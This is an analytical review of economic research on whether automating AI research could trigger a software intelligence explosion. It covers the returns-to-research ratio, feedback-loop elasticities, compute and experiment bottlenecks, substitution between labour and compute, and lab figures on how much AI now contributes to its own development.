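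Eth and Davidson conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the effort behind it, which puts r above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a sequel by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, says both papers draw heavily on the 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues, so neither independently confirms those estimates.

Eth and Davidson then consider what the ratio r leaves out. Researchers can measure efficiency by counting the computing power that a fixed result requires, but new abilities are much harder to quantify. ChatGPT, for example, was more useful than the GPT-3.5 model behind it because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and given it a simple interface, and efficiency measures would miss most of that gain. Leaving out such gains makes estimates of r too low. They still describe an explosion as plausible rather than certain, because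 of the limits on experiments and training time.

Ho and Whitfill show how much the answer depends on the measure of effort. They first counted academic papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling in OpenAlex, a publication database. One advantage of paper counts over staff counts is that researchers who produce more count for more. Chan and colleagues use the resulting estimates, of which the highest is near 1.9, for language models.

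But counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If two-thirds of the research budget went on computing, as they estimate, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models' training efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period, which gives an r of about 0.96.

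The same researchers can therefore estimate r for language models at nearly 1.9 or just under 1, depending on what they count as effort. The second figure may be too low, because OpenAI also learns from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would reduce the measured growth of effort and raise r. But when Ho and Whitfill allow for a fixed supply of computing power under one standard assumption, all their estimates drop below 1.

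The measurements of output are no better. The researchers had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress. They also doubt that efficiency is what people care about, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be of little use. Counting intelligence could raise r, because a more intelligent researcher may be worth far more than an extra one, or lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

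The growth law may also fail at the speeds an intelligence explosion would involve. If λ stays constant, the law implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find that implausible, because some discoveries have to come after others. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the benefit of extra research depends on how good the software already is, so adding many researchers at once can't produce a sudden jump in progress. This version is even harder to fit to the data.

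### From r to the whole feedback loop

The condition that r is above 1 assumes that a gain in efficiency produces an equal gain in research labour. That isn't true today, because people still do much of the research and a better model helps with some tasks more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, replaces the assumption with something companies could measure.

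They use elasticities, which are ratios of percentage changes. If a 1 percent rise in a model's capabilities makes research 0.5 percent more productive, the link between them has an elasticity of 0.5. They multiply the elasticities of a loop's links to find its strength, so one weak link weakens the whole loop, however strong the others are. In the main loop, more efficient algorithms raise capabilities, better capabilities add research effort, and more effort speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

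Alongside this there is a direct effect, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find even with the same effort. Cunningham and colleagues add the two:

direct effect + AI loop > 1

The sum is the same quantity as the growth exponent g. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI has a strength of 0.7. The sum is 1.1, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 1.1 percent, and the percentage growth rate rises too. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, the sum is 0.9, and the percentage growth rate gradually falls unless people add more labour or computers.

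Rearranging the condition brings back r:

r × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The growth law assumes full automation on fixed computers, the special case where the second and third factors multiply to 1. In any other case, a high r is not enough to sustain an acceleration. If r were 2 but each 1 percent gain in efficiency added only 0.3 percent to research effort, the product would be 0.6, which is too low.

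### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three factors as far as they can. They take r as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. On past trends, tripling training compute adds about seven points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

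That leaves the effect of capability on research. They have almost no evidence about it, so they ask how large it would have to be. With computing power fixed, gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient. If r is 1, a one-point gain has to increase research effort by about 15 percent to be enough to produce the next one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research effort would have needed to rise by about 15 percent when it switched models.

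The estimate of the actual effect starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly find that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have more recently reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

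Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Several of their inputs could change that verdict:

- **The rate of software progress.** Estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for the training of large models to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If effort still triples each year, the tenfold figure makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent a point, less than the estimated 9. The 2.5-fold figure raises the threshold to about 18 percent.
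- **The fourfold gain.** Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes engineers' own work, while research needs computing power as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 60 percent, or about 3 percent a point.
- **The use of an average.** The 9 percent covers the whole period since February 2025. If the effect had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17 percent by the end, above the 15 percent threshold.

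The correction for labour's share is the most important of these. With that correction, even an effect that had risen steadily from zero would have reached only about 6 percent per point, which is below the threshold for any of these rates of software progress. So the conclusion that the loop is still too weak holds up fairly well, although the numbers behind it are crude. In a note for METR, which assesses the risks of frontier AI, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

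They are more confident that the effect of a given gain in capability has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Another calculation in their paper suggests how large the effect could become. It should depend on the share of research spending that pays for AI labour, and on how many extra AI workers a gain in quality is worth. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that one point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. At the upper figure, the loop would reach the 15 percent threshold once AI labour made up about half of research spending. At the lower figure, the loop would barely reach the threshold even if all research spending went to AI labour.

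Nobody outside the companies knows the present share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. The trade-off comes from combining two studies of different tasks and older models. But the calculation suggests that automating a modest part of research would leave the loop well below the threshold, and that even full automation might put it only slightly above.

### How an acceleration could fizzle out

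A loop that passes the threshold today could later fall below it, because the elasticities may change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes several ways this could happen, and these affect whether rapid growth would last.

AI might speed up only some of the algorithms that a system depends on. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. Training can never become more than twice as efficient this way, although someone measuring only the improving process would see no slowdown. Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other process too, so growth could come in a series of spurts.

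Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other kinds of efficiency have improved by orders of magnitude and might keep improving. AI may well do best at first on work that takes little compute to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and worse at designing new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Early gains could therefore come disproportionately from algorithms with little room to improve.

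Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and others at METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that they spent about $2,500 worth of labour on each further 1 percent of speed. Their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did.

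Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then gain little by searching longer. In the growth law, this pattern suggests that adding AI labour of the same quality has a low return. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, and it measures the gains from extra spending on one generation of agents. It gives little evidence about how much further a more capable generation would get, and in a self-improving system each generation is more capable than the last.

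Data could be another constraint. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and larger sets of training tasks. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep producing new training tasks, and AI could help design them. Ho and colleagues argue instead that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

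Finally, AI might accelerate only in the abilities that AI research needs. The loop requires systems that are good at improving algorithms, but they need not be good at running a company or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with fast progress in programming and mathematics and slow progress in messier work. This acceleration would sustain itself, but it would not be Bostrom's takeoff, which requires general intelligence far above humanity's. Narrow systems might still discover something that made them broader, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

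Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these outcomes overwhelming, and they say in their note for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Adding loops together

The calculations so far have tracked only training efficiency, but training efficiency and running efficiency can each improve the other. More efficient training produces more capable AI researchers, who can find ways to run models with less compute, and this allows more researchers to work on training.

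Two such loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose that doubling either kind of efficiency, with the other fixed, multiplies its own rate of improvement by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This is less than a doubling, so neither can sustain an acceleration by itself. Now suppose that doubling one also multiplies the other's rate of improvement by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If both double, each improves about 2.14 times as fast as before, so their percentage growth rates rise.

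This example is a small case of a more general result. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. They also include the economy, because higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. This happens when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is above 1, where each entry gives the effect of one stock, such as software or computing power, on the growth of another. In the example with two kinds of efficiency, that eigenvalue is 1.1.

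In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, with just 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The automation in other sectors matters because it lets software progress keep drawing on better hardware and a richer economy. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result, as long as task automation advances fast enough.

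This result and the finding that current loops are too weak could both be right if automation goes much further than it has. The economist Basil Halperin worked on both papers, but the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues measures how much AI contributes now, while the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research. The simulation mainly adds an argument that software would not need an r above 1 by itself, since hardware and investment could make up the difference.

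Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain an acceleration alone, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than measurements, though the higher figure for chip technology fits the historical r of about 5. The loops that are more likely to accelerate are also slower, because they involve laboratories, factories and supply chains. Including them makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but doesn't make a takeoff in months much more likely.

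The economic loop looks stronger in individual AI companies than across the whole economy. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and they can spend it on computers and data, although investors still provide much of their money. Effects on the wider economy are hard to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Politics could also weaken the loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

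In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden instead ask how far software alone could go. They run simulations that hold computing power constant and include an estimate of how far software is from its limits. They find that AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change of method. They warn against trusting the exact numbers. Ten years of progress in one year would still be an enormous change, whether or not r stayed above 1 afterwards.

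### Getting better measurements

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and the existing data, and they want experiments. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much each group discovered. Researchers could also hold the training data fixed to find out how much of the improvement comes from algorithms, or check whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. The last test would be expensive, and only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

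Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also ask companies to publish how they split research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how much computing power they used to train recent models. Those figures would remove much of the guesswork from estimates of r and the 15 percent threshold.

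A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article doubts that the ratio is the right thing to study, and would rather look at the tasks that AI would have to automate and at what prevents it, such as the difficulty of learning from few examples or of continuing to learn after training. This objection is reasonable for now, while the weakest link is probably the one between capability and research. But even if we knew that AI could do every task, we still wouldn't know whether research would then get harder faster than the researchers improved.

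Even perfect data from today's companies would give r only for the levels of software those companies have reached. Researchers would have to keep measuring r as the systems improved, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time to do it.

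## Whether computing power, experiments and time hold research back

Automation could multiply the number of AI researchers a thousandfold within months, but they would still have to share existing computers and wait for training runs to finish. This is the main reason to doubt that optimization power could keep growing once machines did the research. Thorstad appeals to bottlenecks in general, but whether a particular bottleneck matters depends on how easily researchers can work around it and how long it lasts.

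Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and programming and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does them instantly, it takes ten days, so speeding up only the thinking and programming can make the project at most ten times as fast. To make it a thousand times as fast, someone would also have to cut the waiting from ten days to under two and a half hours.

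This arithmetic assumes that the waiting time stays the same. Researchers with far more time to think might plan their experiments better and need fewer of them, but they might also need more experiments as the easy discoveries ran out.

### How well labour can replace computing power

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its computing power per worker by σ percent. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, because plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much the company can produce.

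The standard formula is

research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power, L is labour and γ is the weight of computing power. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266 times its starting level. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under twice its starting level.

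| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The rows differ much less after a tenfold rise in labour than after a millionfold rise. A company could therefore see its research speed up considerably when it first used AI, yet learn little about whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration later.

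Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how critics at Epoch AI based an objection on this formula. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only five or six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's.

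Forethought gives several reasons not to use these figures. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Substitution is also usually easier in the long run, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI that thinks quickly might invent them in days or weeks.

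Forethought guesses that σ for AI research lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds a ceiling below 30 implausibly low. It bases this judgement on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on conversations with people in the field. Its ceilings also depend on giving labour and computing power equal weight. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of research spending at about two-thirds. With that weight, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83, the low end of Forethought's range, falls from 32 to less than 8.

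### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They first worked out how σ affects the conditions for an explosion in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. The low estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assume that σ is exactly 1. With labour's share at one-third, even an r of 1.9 gives a product of only about 0.6.

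If σ is below 1, the condition is much harder to meet, because research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for each company's models. To estimate σ, they looked at whether, as computing power became cheaper relative to labour, each company used more of it per employee, and how much more.

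The analysis has two versions. In the first, researchers need raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for computing power. In the second, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

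The same history can give opposite answers depending on whether the input is measured in computing power or in frontier experiments. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much per employee. It has switched heavily towards the input that became cheaper, which gives a σ of 2. But suppose its largest model has also grown a hundredfold. Each frontier experiment now uses a hundred times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee. It hasn't replaced experiments with labour despite their higher cost, which gives a σ of zero.

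Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That same ratio defines the number of frontier experiments, so their assumption holds it constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate for frontier experiments could be "badly wrong" as a result. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

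The estimate for raw computing power has a different weakness. If that version were correct, accounting for the size of each company's training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu also report qualitatively similar findings in every check they tried, which isn't quite true. When they calculated chip prices another way, the σ for raw computing power fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1.

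They conclude that the answer depends on whether progress needs experiments at the frontier, which they don't claim to know. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, still called the findings "inconclusive".

Tadepalli studies a different shortage, of people to do the research tasks AI can't yet do. His model treats tasks as complements, with a σ of 0.61 taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks and σ were zero, research could run at most ten times as fast, as in the 100-day project. At a σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, and it rises roughly sixfold each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Those tasks therefore limit research less if AI keeps taking over some of them.

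Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has been cutting the human share by a factor of about 2.5, easily enough to keep the ceiling from holding research back. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and that this length keeps growing. The conditions for an explosion hold in 49 percent of his simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. When they fail, it is usually because AI labour doesn't become cheaper fast enough. But he leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

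### Experiments at frontier scale

The most important reply to the argument that a shortage of computing power holds research back is that better software lets researchers run more of the experiments they need on the same computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

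The following example shows how much depends on the reply. AI does all the research, r is 1.25 (with λ at 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Labour and computing power start with equal weight.

| What limits research | Time for a thousandfold gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|
| Labour alone | 2.9 years |
| Labour and fixed computing power, σ = 1 | 15 years |
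| Labour and fixed computing power, σ = 0.83 | 28 years |
| Labour and fixed computing power, σ = 0.5 | 101 years |
| Labour and experiments that get cheaper as fast as AI labour does | 2.9 years, whatever σ is |

In the last row, both inputs grow together, so it makes no difference how well one can replace the other. If labour and experiments are complements, the acceleration can continue even if experiments grow somewhat more slowly than labour, as long as each doubling of software efficiency increases the number of experiments the same hardware can run by more than 1/r doublings, which is 0.8 in this example. The size of that increase may therefore matter more than σ, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates measures it.

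Sceptics can answer that low-compute experiments on old models are of little use, because researchers need to test ideas on models near the current frontier, and those models grow as fast as efficiency allows. In Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier experiments, better algorithms don't help at all, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the frontier model in the same proportion.

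Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run considerably fewer of these experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. But the number of researchers and the total amount of computing power were also rising, and in a software-only explosion the computing power would stay fixed.

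Small experiments would help greatly if their results carried over to large models. A laboratory that could learn what it needed from models a thousandth the size of its largest could run a thousand experiments with the computing power it would otherwise use for one. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage of this kind doesn't change whether growth accelerates. Like an overhang, it raises the pace once. Lasting acceleration would require AI to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

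Some evidence suggests that experiments on small models could easily miss improvements that show up mainly in large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because those were the models companies were building. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

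This bottleneck could begin to ease before any of the others. AI could plan experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and speed up the code that runs them, without needing new machines. But checking that a result holds for frontier models would still take a frontier training run.

### Waiting for training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Some discoveries also have to come in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines which one to run next. If each round of research takes some minimum time, growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic.

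More efficient training could shorten the rounds. At the recent rate of improvement, roughly threefold a year, a run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days a year later and ten days the year after, for a model of the same ability on the same computers. But a company could instead use the efficiency gain to train a better model in the same time, so companies that want the most capable model possible may keep their runs long.

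Engineers can improve AI without a full training run by making a finished model cheaper to operate, training it further on particular skills or building better software around it. Forethought argues that a limit on one kind of research need not prevent superintelligence, because AI needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck. However, some of these methods can produce only limited gains.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how far better choices of hypothesis could make up for slow tests. Each simulated researcher picked and tested one hypothesis at a time. One that deliberately picked the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise chose at random, could progress at most nine times as fast as one that did so 10 percent of the time. Always picking the best hypothesis added almost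 nothing more, because few wasted tests were left to avoid. Even a researcher that always did so needed 902 time units to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

That floor follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. The assumption fits experiments on living cells better than experiments on software, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work is much less limited. AI research falls in between, since its experiments are digital but some take months.

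### Data

How quickly a shortage of data would ease depends on where the data come from. AI could write new programming and mathematics problems about as fast as the software improved, but information about patients or customers arrives only as fast as events happen to them, however much AI labour is available.

If AI lacked data only on such practical work, the feedback loop could continue but might produce just the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

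Wider use of AI would help, because every new use generates data that developers could train on. This feedback loop can run only as fast as the economy adopts AI, and its strength is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, let alone of how much further progress a given amount of spending would produce. More efficient learning could also reduce the need for data, since people master many skills from far fewer examples than models are trained on.

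### Chips and power

Tadepalli holds hardware fixed, as do Whitfill and Wu. This is reasonable over a few months but too pessimistic over several years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would grow tenfold in just under two years and a thousandfold in nearly six.

If computing power strictly limited research, research effort would grow 3.3-fold a year, in line with the growth in chips, even with unlimited AI labour. With an r of 1, software efficiency would also grow 3.3-fold a year, close to its recent pace. Progress could therefore stay rapid even under a severe shortage of computing power, provided that hardware kept growing.

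The computing power used to train notable models may not keep growing at its recent rate. It has been growing faster than total computing capacity is growing now, and no single use can outgrow the total forever. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the whole economy as possible limits. In the United States, developers have cancelled data-centre projects worth $85 billion over the past three years. Halperin argues in forthcoming work that economic growth may be too slow to pay for continued investment in AI research.

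AI could help relieve a hardware shortage. Chip design is mostly mental work, so AI could speed it up sooner than chip production, but a better design helps only after a factory has made the chips. Building more factories, and the power stations to supply them, would probably take years, at least until robots could do much of the construction. Design and production would also eventually reach their own limits, as Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out.

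### What ends an explosion and what only slows it

An input can end an explosion if research can't do without it, its supply stays fixed and better software doesn't let researchers do more with it. Frontier experiments would be such an input if no smaller test could replace them. Research effort would approach a ceiling while discoveries kept getting harder, so the percentage growth rate would fall. The human share of research would have the same effect if it stopped shrinking. If AI never learned to do the last tenth of the tasks, Tadepalli's ceiling would stay at 370 times human research effort, or at ten times if work on other tasks couldn't substitute for them.

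A delay is less serious, though how much it slows progress depends on how much a system can learn from a single round. If each round takes at least a month, a thousandfold gain in ability takes at least ten months when each round doubles the system's ability, but at least nearly 12 years when each round improves it by 5 percent.

Limits on training hardware may instead cap a model's capability. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training computing power multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then acquires ten times as many chips, capability rises a hundredfold, because the algorithms are already good enough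 to make full use of them. A software explosion could therefore stall for years and resume when more hardware arrived.

Forethought concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to block an intelligence explosion at the start but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could make computing power for training go 100,000 times as far within a year. Even on the table's assumptions, a shortage could start to limit progress earlier than this suggests. At a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour yields only a third of the progress it would yield at a σ of 1.

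## How much AI now contributes to its own improvement

Nobody has measured how close today's AI is to Bostrom's crossover, where a system supplies more than half of the effort that improves it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much work their researchers give to AI, and METR has estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. These figures have risen sharply in 2026, but converting any of them into a share of optimization power requires several doubtful assumptions.

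### What the laboratories count

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading, so errors that the models share could affect both the work and the rating.

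The futurist Ramez Naam, who wrote an essay that month arguing against a runaway explosion, points out that Anthropic's data also show Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which is a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By mid-August, OpenAI was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

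OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration*, which estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of assignments to launch one and 25 percent of those to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

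### Why a share of tasks is not a share of optimization power

Suppose Anthropic's 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude did that share instantly. The other 74 percent would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast, the maximum if Claude contributed nothing else. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks. If it made another 64 percent of the work go twice as fast and left the last 10 percent unchanged, research would go 2.4 times as fast, and the index would still be 26 percent.

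The true effect could also be much smaller than 1.35, because cheap labour encourages people to add tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a team that completes 100 tasks a week has an AI run 35 extra checks, the AI leads 26 percent of the team's tasks, even though the people still complete 100. Optimization power hasn't risen if those checks find nothing useful.

Agent-workdays are even harder to interpret. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday would put AI's share of research labour at 76 percent, well past the crossover. But an agent can spend eight hours on a task that a person would finish in one, or get it wrong. eWeek describes the agents as doing bounded tasks that people have chosen, with little high-level planning. Gear Live (2026) quotes OpenAI's own warning that the overall pace of progress "likely won't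 keep pace" with these measures.

Bostrom weights optimization power by quality, so it matters who has the important ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training said people had come up with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all their main ideas to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

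*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents were given research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. Still, the result fits what OpenAI's researchers describe: agents are much better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth doing or whether it has worked.

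Another of OpenAI's surveys comes closer to measuring optimization power. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that the median respondent considered 60 researchers with agents as productive as 100 without them, a ratio of about 1.67.

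We can convert both answers into total research effort. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of effort and labour for the rest, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI's spending, the headcount answer implies that agents raise effort by 19 percent, and the computing answer implies 27 percent. If the two inputs have equal weight, the figures are 29 and 20 percent. The two answers agree fairly well, and they suggest that AI supplies about a fifth of the research effort at OpenAI, far short of the crossover.

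These are still opinions, and losing 40 percent of a team for three months would cause disruption that has little to do with how useful agents are. Staff would therefore be reluctant to trade away colleagues, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's agents are worth seven times as much as OpenAI's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

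### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were adding a great deal of optimization power, progress should be faster, unless AI research had become harder at the same time. Progress across the whole industry shows little sign of a recent change in pace. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Even if the two versions were exactly comparable, OpenAI's rate would be only 17 percent higher.

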